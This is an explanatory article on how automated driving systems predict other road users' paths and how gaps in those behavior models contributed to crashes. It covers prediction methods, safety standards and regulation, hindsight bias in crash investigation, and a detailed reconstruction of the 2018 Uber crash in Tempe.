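# Autonomous vehicle crashes traced to gaps in models of road-user behavior

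## How does a self-driving car predict what others on the road will do?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving while it is active. It locates the people and vehicles around the car using cameras, radars and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Because a car at city speed takes several seconds to stop or change lanes smoothly, the ADS also estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds, which engineers call path prediction. The estimate relies on a behavior model, which is everything the ADS assumes or has learned about how road users move, whether engineers wrote it as rules or trained it from data.

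A gap in a behavior model is a situation for which the model gives a wrong prediction, an overconfident one, or none. In several crashes of automated vehicles in the United States, the sensors had detected the other person or vehicle, but the software predicted the wrong movement or had no prediction for the situation. In the two best-known cases, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a driverless taxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. Cruise, Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox have had other failures of this kind.

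### From detection to braking

Suppose a car is traveling along a city street at 15 meters per second (about 34 mph). A cyclist is riding 50 meters ahead, close to the curb, at 5 meters per second (11 mph). The car gains 10 meters every second, so it will catch up in 5 seconds. A van is parked 15 meters in front of the cyclist, who will reach it in 3 seconds and will probably swing out into the car's lane to get past.

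Prediction starts with detection, in which software groups a cluster of laser returns and a patch of camera image into one object at one position. The software then assigns the object a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. Uber's test cars also had a class called "other" for unknown objects, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents.

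Tracking links the detections of one object over time. If a cyclist moves half a meter in a tenth of a second, the speed is 5 meters per second. An error of 10 centimeters in either position would change that result by 1 meter per second, so trackers usually smooth their estimates over a longer period. The stored past positions are the object's tracking history. An object with only one recorded position has no history, and the software cannot compute its speed or direction from position alone.

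Path prediction extends a road user's track forward in time and passes the result to the planner, which chooses the car's own path and speed. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the planner uses the predicted paths to rule out those of its own that could end in a collision. If the plan still fails, the car can fall back on an emergency response, usually hard braking.

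A late or wrong prediction costs time, and the brakes have to make up for it. In the example, the car must slow to the cyclist's speed before the distance between them runs out. The braking this takes grows quickly:

| When braking starts | Distance left | Steady braking that just avoids contact |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds before the cyclist swings out | 50 m | 1 m/s² |
| As the cyclist swings out | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
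| 1 second later | 10 m | 5 m/s² |
| 1.5 seconds later | 5 m | 10 m/s² |

A passenger would hardly notice the braking in the top row. The braking in the bottom row is about the limit of good tires on a dry road, and it is harder than some systems permit. The NTSB reported, for example, that Uber's 2018 software capped automatic braking at 7 m/s².

### Extending the velocity, assigning a goal, learning from traffic

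The simplest way to predict an object's path is to assume it will keep its current velocity. If *p* is its position and *v* its velocity, the predicted position after *h* seconds is *p* + *h* · *v*. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019), Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues compared this rule with neural networks on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in places such as university campuses and pedestrian zones. Each method received 3.2 seconds of a person's movement and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The constant-velocity rule was off by 0.39 meters on average, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 meters for two leading neural networks that also predicted a single path.

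That result is old and comes from people strolling, not crossing in front of cars, but it still has some support. *Exploring Shared Gaussian Occupancies for Tracking-Free* treats a single most likely path as sufficient for slow-moving pedestrians up to 6 seconds ahead, while cyclists and vehicles need several. However, an average can hide large errors. In a scene that Schöller and colleagues illustrate, the rule's worst miss was a pedestrian who suddenly made a sharp turn, which they judged unpredictable from past motion. For the cyclist in the example, the rule predicts a position after 3 seconds that is still next to the curb, at the back of the parked van, and a moment later predicts one inside the van.

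Another method assigns the object a goal based on its class and its place on the map, then draws a path toward that goal. For example, it predicts that a car in a left-turn lane will turn left and that a cyclist in a traffic lane will continue along it. Uber's 2018 software partly used this method. The *map based prediction* component of Autoware, an open-source driving system, applies a simple version to people at crosswalks. If the person is moving, the software adds a path to the crosswalk exit in the direction of movement. If the person is standing still, it adds a path to each side, because the data doesn't show which way the person will go.

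Rules of this kind are easy to read and check, and their limits are easy to see. In Autoware's *behavior velocity crosswalk module*, the planner yields to a person whose predicted path intersects an area that extends a set number of meters before and after the crosswalk. The rule doesn't cover someone who crosses midblock, far from any crosswalk, so the car then depends on whatever other software it has for handling pedestrians. Traffic law helps narrow down the possible goals, but only to the extent that people obey it. Abdel Madjid and colleagues list speeding, turning from the wrong lane and running red lights among the violations that a predictor has to allow for.

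The prevailing method is deep learning from recorded traffic, according to the survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Engineers show a neural network a few seconds of a recorded scene, compare its forecast with what the road users did next, and adjust the network to reduce the error. A network trained on many recordings of cyclists passing parked vans can forecast that a cyclist will swing out around one, without anyone writing a rule for it. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo research models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers to predict the next 11 seconds from the previous 5. Forecasts improved steadily with more computing power.

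Rare events are harder to predict because recorded driving may not include them. An event that occurs on average once in a million hours of driving has about a 64 percent chance of never occurring in 447,000 hours. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for a given computing budget, the best prediction model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, with correspondingly more of the budget going to data. They suspect that this is partly because less common driving behavior takes so many examples to learn. A written rule can cover an event that nobody has recorded, if someone anticipated it.

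### Several road users, several futures

A cyclist approaching a van from behind might swing out around it, or might brake and wait. A predictor that outputs a single path can include only one of these possibilities. Most current systems output several paths, each with a probability, such as 70 percent for swinging out and 30 percent for waiting.

Road users also respond to each other, and a separate forecast for each of them misses this. Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, give the example of two cars for which separate forecasts are each plausible, although together they put both cars in the same intersection at the same moment. A planner that works from such forecasts may brake for no reason, drive too timidly, or carry out an unsafe plan. Joint prediction forecasts whole scenes instead. In simplified form:

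P(future) = α₁ · P(scene 1) + α₂ · P(scene 2) + … + α_K · P(scene K)

Each scene contains one path for every road user, and the weight α is the confidence in that scene. One can build scenes by combining separate forecasts for each road user and multiplying their confidence scores, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight road users with six paths each give almost 1.7 million combinations. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore kept only the most probable combinations at each step, and compared this shortcut with networks trained on whole scenes from the start.

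Baniodeh and colleagues forecast the movements of up to eight road users jointly, and one of them can be the automated car itself. Their model predicts a small movement for each road user, then predicts the next movement based on all the previous ones, much as a language model produces text word by word. If a cyclist moves left at one instant, that can change the forecast for the car behind at the next. Other designs combine separate and joint forecasting. *JAM* (2025) starts with separate forecasts because models trained directly on joint scenes often miss some of the things each road user might do. *SHARP* (2026) also combines separate forecasts into a set of joint ones, using an additional network layer.

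The training method affects which possible futures a model predicts. Konstantinidis and colleagues explain that a common scheme corrects only the forecast closest to what happened. The other forecasts get no feedback and can become implausible. The aim of joint prediction also has a side effect. A model that learns not to predict collisions between road users will usually be right, because people usually avoid them, but it will give little weight to the occasions when they do collide.

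Companies publish less about the software in their cars than researchers do about their models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that both predicts what others will do and generates the car's own path, which a separate layer in the car then checks. Some competitors use a single "end-to-end" network from sensors to driving. A Waymo vice president argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this adds risk, though Waymo has an interest in criticizing its rivals. A separate check can catch a path that conflicts with the model's predictions, but it can catch a wrong prediction only if it uses other information.

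### Correct, given the assumption

The planner treats the forecast as an assumption. Suppose the automated driving system predicts with near certainty that a cyclist will stay by the curb, and the planner computes a pass at full speed with a meter and a half to spare. If the cyclist swings out, the car can hit them even though the planner's computation contains no error.

Engineers can formally state what a component assumes about its environment in an assume-guarantee contract. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) explains that if the environment satisfies the "assume" part of the contract, the component satisfies the "guarantee" part. The planner's contract, for example, might guarantee that the car will not touch anyone if every road user stays within half a meter of a predicted path. If a cyclist strays farther than that, the guarantee no longer applies.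 *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) notes that correct behavior in traffic as a whole is no longer guaranteed once one road user acts outside what another's contract assumes.

Assumptions can also be a matter of degree. *Pacti* (2023) uses the example of a car at a crosswalk, where a perception component must distinguish between a pedestrian, another object and nothing, and a controller acts on the result. Because perception makes mistakes, the controller can meet its safety requirement only with some probability. The method starts with the probability required of the whole car and calculates the share of pedestrians that perception must recognize.

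In practice, many assumptions stay unwritten. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of safety guarantees for software-controlled machines, found that these guarantees come with assumptions about perception less often than one would expect, given how often perception errors lead to unsafe behavior. Writing an assumption down gives engineers a specific statement to test. They can also weaken the assumption, as formal worst-case models do by allowing other road users a wider range of movement, but this usually makes the car more cautious.

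### What a gap can look like

The cases involve five kinds of gap, and one crash can combine several of them.

- A behavior is missing. If no rule or learned pattern covers a cyclist riding against traffic, the software will not predict that path, however clearly the sensors register the cyclist.
- The object is in the wrong class. A cyclist classed as an unknown stationary object gets the forecast for stationary objects, and good rules for cyclists make no difference.
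- The prediction is too confident. The software puts the chance that the cyclist stays by the curb at 99 percent when 80 would be right, and the planner leaves too little room.
- The model does not consider a collision between two others. It forecasts the cyclist and a car in the next lane, but no future in which that car hits the cyclist and changes where both of them go.
- Nothing describes a person after contact. Someone lying on the road or caught under a car no longer moves like a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the model may have no other pattern to apply.

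These problems call for different remedies. More recorded traffic may correct a model's overconfidence about cyclists near parked vans, but it is unlikely to include many examples of a person under a car.

### Who investigates, and what they mean by a cause

Under federal law, the NTSB investigates only the highway accidents it selects, and it coordinates with any state investigation. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the agency investigates about 60 road, rail, sea and pipeline accidents a year in total and usually takes 12 to 24 months to complete a final report. Companies can join an investigation as parties, which gives the agency access to their data and expertise. The NTSB does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

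The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can open its own inquiries into defects. It also receives recall reports, in which manufacturers declare a safety defect. *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015), NHTSA's federal rule on these filings, gives a manufacturer five working days to report a defect after either the manufacturer or the agency determines that it exists. The report must describe the defect and its risk, the events that led to the finding, and the remedy. State agencies that license automated cars may also investigate, using the permit as leverage. A company can also hire outside lawyers or engineers, who may see logs that nobody else sees, but the company pays them and defines their task.

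The word "cause" means different things in these documents. A probable cause is the NTSB's conclusion about what chiefly explains the accident, and a contributing factor is a further condition that helped bring it about. The cause in a recall report is narrower because it is the manufacturer's own description of a fault in its product. A distracted safety driver or a badly lit street will normally not appear there, even if either mattered more.

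A gap in a behavior model is rarely the only cause of a crash traced to it. In the Tempe case, the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators, the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and weak state supervision of testing. The NTSB cited the software's failure to classify the pedestrian correctly and predict her path only in its findings, as a limitation whose risk Uber had not adequately managed.

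## What does it take to show that a behavior could have been modeled in advance?

An investigator can establish that an automated car predicted the wrong path without settling whether its designers should have known better. Once a crash has exposed a gap, almost any gap looks avoidable. To show that it really was avoidable, one needs a yes to four questions, answered from what people knew and what software could do before the crash:

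1. Was the behavior known, from statistics, traffic law or earlier incidents?
2. Could the model represent it?
3. Did the data available to the car show it early enough?
4. Would acting on it have avoided or reduced the harm without an unacceptable number of false alarms?

### Four invented crashes

Suppose a driverless car hits a child who runs across the road to an ice cream van. Driving instructors warn learners about this, so the behavior was known. If the car instead hits a man being dragged across the road by a large kite, there may be no record anywhere of this happening before. A behavior counts as known if anyone who took reasonable care to look would have found it, so a company can't plead ignorance of accident statistics it never read.

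Whether a failure was avoidable depends on what engineers could have built with the methods of the time, even if the model in the car could not represent the behavior. Suppose the software classes a roller skater as a pedestrian, and its pedestrian model never predicts a speed above 3 meters per second. If the skater is moving at 6 meters per second, the model's two-second forecast will be at least 6 meters short, and more tracking data won't correct it. Engineers could easily have built a model that represented the skater by raising the speed limit in the software.

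Half a second often decides whether a car can stop in time. Suppose a car is traveling at 15 meters per second (34 mph) when a person steps out from behind a truck 12 meters ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 16 meters to stop, so it hits the person at about 7.5 meters per second (17 mph) even if the software reacts instantly. Half a second earlier, the car was 19.5 meters away and could have stopped. Whether the software could have predicted the person's movement in time therefore depends on whether the car's sensors had registered any sign of the person by then, such as feet under the truck. A bystander's video can't show this, even if the person is clearly visible in it, because the software didn't have that footage.

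Acting on weak signs causes false alarms. Suppose a fleet of cars passes 200,000 people a day who are standing at the curb, and one of them steps out without looking. Braking hard for everyone at the curb would protect that person, but it would also cause 199,999 needless stops, some of them with another car close behind. If the cars braked only when a foot left the curb, they might brake 100 times a day, 99 of them needlessly, and they would have less time to stop. They could also slow down a little near crowded curbs, which might make an otherwise fatal impact survivable. How many needless stops are too many is a judgment that depends on how hard the cars brake.

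### Representing a behavior and thinking of it

An engineer could raise the skater's speed limit in minutes, but only after someone had thought of skaters. The software determines whether a model could represent a behavior, but whether anyone would have thought of it depends on what people had seen and read, and how many other problems took up their time.

Everyone knows that a drunk person outside a bar may stumble off the curb, but no model can predict when. At best, a model can assign a probability to the stumble so that the vehicle leaves more room. Conversely, software can represent some behavior that nobody planned for. If it can track an object moving at any speed in any direction, it can represent the path of the man with the kite.

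The distinction is somewhat less clear for models trained on recorded traffic, because they can learn how skaters move without anyone having thought about skaters. But someone still has to think of skaters to check whether the recordings include enough of them.

### Foreseeing the chain or covering the outcome

Suppose a gust of wind tears an awning off a market stall, the awning hits a man carrying a ladder, and he staggers backward into the road. No designer would list that sequence, but a designer could well have provided for its outcome with a broader category that applies whatever the cause, such as "a person may enter the lane from any side."

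Whether a behavior was known in advance depends on how one describes the crash. Any crash is unprecedented if described in enough detail, and foreseeable if described only as something getting in the way of a car. A broad category is useful evidence only if planning for it would have changed what the car did without unacceptable drawbacks. A car that expected every person on the sidewalk to jump out at any moment could not drive down a shopping street, which is why designers following IEEE 2846, a standard on assumptions about other road users, set limits on the behavior they allow for.

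Courts have also had to decide how specifically to describe what should have been foreseen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left a manhole open in Edinburgh under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that severely burned him. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion. It still held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the exact way they happened did not matter. By that reasoning, a company could be at fault for an outcome it should have covered, even if the chain of events was bizarre. This does not settle whether its software could have covered the outcome, or what trade-offs that would have involved.

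### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Engineers have their own vocabulary for hazards that arise although nothing in the car is broken. ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality," sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behavior:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car handles cyclists at the curb, and tests confirm it | Engineers know that the car underestimates skaters |
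| **Unknown** | Nobody has considered unicyclists, but the car would cope | Nobody has considered skaters, and the car would hit one |

The developer has to shrink the sets of both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Engineers must discover an unknown hazardous scenario, by analysis or testing, before they can fix it or keep the car away from it. Under the standard, they have to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but they don't have to find every such scenario.

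ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is an incomplete or wrong description of what the system should do, such as one that omits the fact that people on skates move fast. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation that keeps the system from meeting a sound description, such as a camera's inability to distinguish a skater from a walker in heavy rain. When a behavior is missing from a model, the gap is usually an insufficiency of specification. A wrong classification or an overconfident forecast can be either kind.

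The table records only what the developer knew, so it can't be used by itself to determine whether a behavior was known beforehand. A scenario can be unknown inside a company but familiar to every traffic police officer in the city. But an entry in the "known and hazardous" cell is about the strongest evidence of prior knowledge there is, if it predates the crash.

European law has adopted some of this language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from sources that include functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable errors by other road users. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that other road users will follow the rules.

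### The competent and careful driver

Regulators have also compared the automated system with a good human driver. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" and requires it to anticipate situations such as another vehicle cutting in. If a competent and careful human driver could be expected to recognize that a collision has happened, the system must respond as traffic law requires, for example by stopping.

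If an ordinary driver would have coped with an event, the designers have a weak defense in saying it was too strange to imagine. A careful driver has no list of scenarios. She has probably never seen a kite drag a man across a road, but she would brake for him. Comparing the vehicle with a human driver can also favor the designers, since nobody expects a careful driver to avoid someone who jumps out a car's length ahead.

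This imaginary driver is hard to turn into a test. Some computer models of the careful driver either brake fully or do nothing, and they react only once danger is apparent, so they leave out the defensive driver who slows down in advance. In simulations of 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in, one model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three cases where the humans had not. A second model generally braked much earlier than the humans, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The same automated car could therefore look careless or exemplary depending on which model a regulator picked.

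The EU regulation requires an ADS to handle all "reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for. Critical scenarios include edge cases with an exceptionally low probability, so rarity alone does not exempt a scenario. However, the regulation sets no probability below which a scenario stops being foreseeable. A risk is unreasonable under the regulation if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

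The European Commission's list of track tests also addresses false alarms to a small extent, since in one test the car must not brake hard for an object it can safely drive over. Checking prediction is harder. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, welcomed the requirement for anticipatory behavior in its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)*, but objected that the tests did not ensure that anyone would verify it. The group also criticized the draft for not systematically including wheelchair users and e-scooter riders. The adopted text does name scooters and wheelchair users among the road users that an ADS must detect and respond to.

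### The 2026 UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted rules for fully automated driving on all kinds of roads. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum passed identical rules twice, once under a 1958 treaty whose members recognize each other's vehicle approvals and once under a 1998 treaty without such recognition.

The version under the 1958 treaty was not yet in force in early October 2026. A July 30 notice from the United Nations (2026) provisionally numbers it 185. Under the notice, the regulation will be considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, by the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported a wait of roughly one month, which doesn't fit that procedure.

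The United States voted for the version under the 1998 treaty, but the vote did not change US law. Each country decides through its own process whether to adopt such a text, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considered it almost certain that the United States would not copy the text into its regulations.

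The January 2026 draft's central requirement was that an ADS be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to argue this in a safety case, a structured set of claims backed by evidence. Sidley noted that the draft set no numerical performance requirements. The co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

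There is also no single official version of the careful driver. A proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, without presuming that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore set different thresholds and both comply. The working party was still considering revisions to the guidance in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

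None of these rules applied to Uber in Tempe in 2018 or Cruise in San Francisco in 2023. They are useful as a later statement of what regulators consider reasonable, but using them to judge these earlier crashes requires care.

### How an outcome changes the estimate

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one part of his first experiment, participants read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the war ended. Each of the other four groups was told that a different outcome had happened.

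Participants who didn't know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34 percent, compared with 57 percent among those told that the British had won. The average for a Gurkha victory rose from 21 to 38 percent among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Since the groups had received incompatible endings, the increases can't all reflect better insight into the war. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias remained.

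In *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated that second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome rates its likelihood higher than about 73 percent of those who don't.

Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested hindsight bias on a decision closer to engineering than historical wars are: whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of the participants who judged beforehand considered a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. A majority of those who learned that the flood had happened considered the same decision negligent. Instructions designed to counteract the bias made no significant difference, so a crash investigator probably can't correct for it just by trying to be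 fair.

### Why a fix proves little, and what proves more

After a crash, the manufacturer often changes the software, replays the recorded scene and reports that the new version avoids the collision. This is good evidence that a model could represent the behavior, and some evidence that using such a model would have helped. It is weak evidence that anyone could have seen the gap beforehand, because the engineers learned from the crash what to look for.

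Suppose there are 1,000 rare behaviors that the software can't handle, and each takes one day to fix. After a crash, the engineers can fix the relevant one in a day, so the omission looks careless, but before the crash they would have needed 1,000 days to fix them all, and nobody had listed them. The fix may also cause problems that don't show up in a replay of the crash. A rule that makes the car brake earlier for people near parked trucks will pass the replay even if it also makes the car stop needlessly on every delivery street, so the engineers also have to test the new version in ordinary traffic.

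US courts make a similar distinction. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars parties from using later repairs to prove negligence or a defect, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. A court may still admit evidence of the repairs to show that a precaution was feasible, if the other side disputes that. In terms of the four questions, a repair can help show that the model could represent the behavior, but not that the company should have known about it.

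Evidence from before the crash is stronger. A similar earlier incident shows that the behavior occurs and, if the company's own cars were involved, that the company had a chance to notice it. Published statistics and traffic law show what any designer could have looked up. An internal document, such as a test report or an engineer's warning, can show that the company knew. A competitor's car that already handled the situation shows that the technology was ready, though that car may have used different sensors.

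Hindsight can also distort how investigators use this evidence. A company with 10,000 open software problems will probably have one that resembles any given crash, and investigators who search for it will find it. They need to ask how the warning ranked at the time, how many others ranked as high, and whether anyone had proposed a remedy. They can also borrow Fischhoff's design by mixing the moments before the crash with similar scenes that ended harmlessly, then showing them all to engineers who don't know the outcomes. If those engineers pick out the crash scene no more often than they would by chance, the warning signs were probably clear only in retrospect.

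## Why did Uber's test car not predict the pedestrian's path in Tempe, and could it have?

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, more than 100 meters from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was approaching at about 44 mph. Its operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

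The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was in the road and the car was more than 100 meters away. The software never classed her as a pedestrian and never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It could have predicted this from data it already had, because she was walking toward the car's lane, apparently at a steady pace.

### The last 5.6 seconds

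At the crash site, two northbound lanes go straight ahead, and two left-turn lanes begin to form between them and the median. Herzberg was walking from the median side, so she crossed the left-turn lanes, then the left through lane, and then entered the right through lane, where the car was. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her from the car's log. Each row below applies until the next one:

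| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stays in place |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stays in place |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying in place and the left through lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stays in place |
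| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The first row comes from radar data and the others from lidar data. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every forecast placed Herzberg outside the car's lane, so the software had no reason to brake for her. The car began to slow slightly, but only because it was going to turn right at the next intersection.

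At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane. The software now classed her as an unknown object that would stay where it was, and it planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking to the right, so the plan would have taken the car toward where she was heading. Three-tenths of a second later, there was no longer room for the maneuver, and the software classed the situation as an emergency.

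The car then delayed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, it sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The operator looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

Even the last forecast was wrong, since it showed a bicycle traveling along the car's lane rather than a person crossing it. The software detected the emergency from where Herzberg already was, without ever correctly predicting where she was going.

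### How a change of class erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path in stages. It first combined data from the lidar, radar and cameras to classify the object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other." It then gave most objects a goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to follow that lane. Finally, it combined the goal with the object's tracking history to generate several possible paths.

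The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other," because it had no basis for guessing where an unknown object was headed. It treated the object as static and did not count it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. This might be reasonable for a plastic bag or a traffic cone, but the software treated Herzberg the same way whenever it classed her as "other."

When an object's class changed, the software also stopped using its tracking history. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, says the new path depended only on the object's class and goal. Herzberg's class changed at least seven times. After most of these changes, the software had no earlier positions to calculate her speed from, so it predicted that she would stay put. If the class then stayed the same for a moment, the software used the new history and the goal to predict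 that she would travel along the left lane.

Herzberg's earlier positions were useful even though the labels were wrong, because relabeling an object doesn't change its position or motion. Discarding the history may still have made some sense as a precaution. If the software first merges a parked car and a pedestrian into one object and then separates them, the old positions can give the pedestrian a false speed.

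### Two statements about jaywalking

The NTSB wrote that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." In the same report, it explained that the software might predict a midblock crossing from a person's observed velocity if it continually detected that person and classified them as a pedestrian.

The statements are compatible because they concern different parts of the prediction. Away from crosswalks, the software couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road, so it couldn't anticipate that someone standing at the curb would start to cross. But once a recognized pedestrian was walking, it could project their movement forward, much as the constant-velocity rule does. Herzberg was already walking when the radar detected her, so the software could have projected her path this way if it had classed her as a pedestrian and kept doing so.

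According to the NTSB's later analysis, Uber's software could identify pedestrians but had no jaywalking goal to assign them. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported, when the investigation's documents came out, that the car couldn't recognize pedestrians away from crosswalks at all. This simplification is widely shared, and one earlier NTSB passage can be read the same way, because it gives the lack of a crosswalk as the reason the software never classed the victim as a pedestrian.

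The reason the classification failed is less certain. The bicycle may have made Herzberg harder to classify, since a person walking beside one is shaped partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist. It was also dark, and she wore a dark coat. On the recorded video, she became visible only about two seconds before impact, starting with her shoes. The NTSB observed only that identifying objects is difficult for any ADS.

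Adding a midblock-crossing goal for pedestrians would not have been enough to predict the pedestrian's path, because the software never classed her as one. Keeping her tracking history might not have been enough either. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classing her as a bicycle, which gave it a new history, but it still predicted that she would follow the left lane. A longer history might have outweighed the assumption that bicycles follow lanes, but that is unclear from the record. The software needed some way for her sideways movement to override that assumption.

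### One second without braking

The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking at a rate (called jerk) above 5 m/s³. A car limited to 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to build up to braking at 7 m/s².

In an emergency, the software withheld the planned braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The operator could also take over during that second, but the car gave no alert until it was over. That timing comes from the NTSB's final report; IEEE Spectrum reported that the alert came at the start.

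If the hazard remained after the second had passed, the software calculated whether braking within its limits would prevent the collision. If so, the car braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it alerted the operator and slowed gradually. It therefore would not brake hard just to reduce the impact speed from 40 mph to 20 mph, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive at the lower speed.

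Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable in a system under development. It objected more to combining that delay with the rule against braking when braking could soften an impact but not prevent it. The design relied on the operator to intervene in both cases.

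### When did the car have to start braking?

At 44.3 mph, the car was traveling at 19.8 meters per second. Under the 2018 limits, its stopping distance has two parts:

- While the brakes build up to 7 m/s² over 1.4 seconds, the car slows by 4.9 m/s and covers 19.8 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 = 25.4 meters.
- From the remaining 14.9 m/s, it then stops in 14.9² / (2 × 7) = 15.9 meters.

The total is about 41 meters, which the car would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. To stop before reaching Herzberg, it therefore had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that point, the software classified her as a cyclist and predicted that she would ride along the next lane.

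After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. If the braking limit stayed at 7 m/s², the car could have waited half a second longer:

| Braking | Stopping distance | Latest start before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | 41 m | 2.1 s |
| 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | 31 m | 1.6 s |
| 9 m/s², at once | 22 m | 1.1 s |

The last row uses a deceleration of 0.92 g, which Tempe police calculated the car could achieve on that road. It leaves out the fraction of a second that brakes take to reach full force.

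By these figures, removing action suppression, the one-second delay, would have made a large difference only if Uber had also let the car brake more abruptly. The car was about 22 meters from the point of impact when the software recognized the emergency, based on its recorded speeds. If it had braked at once under the 2018 limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph, because the braking would have taken most of the remaining time to build up. Under the later jerk limit, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. Full braking would have stopped the car just short of her or reduced the impact to a low speed.

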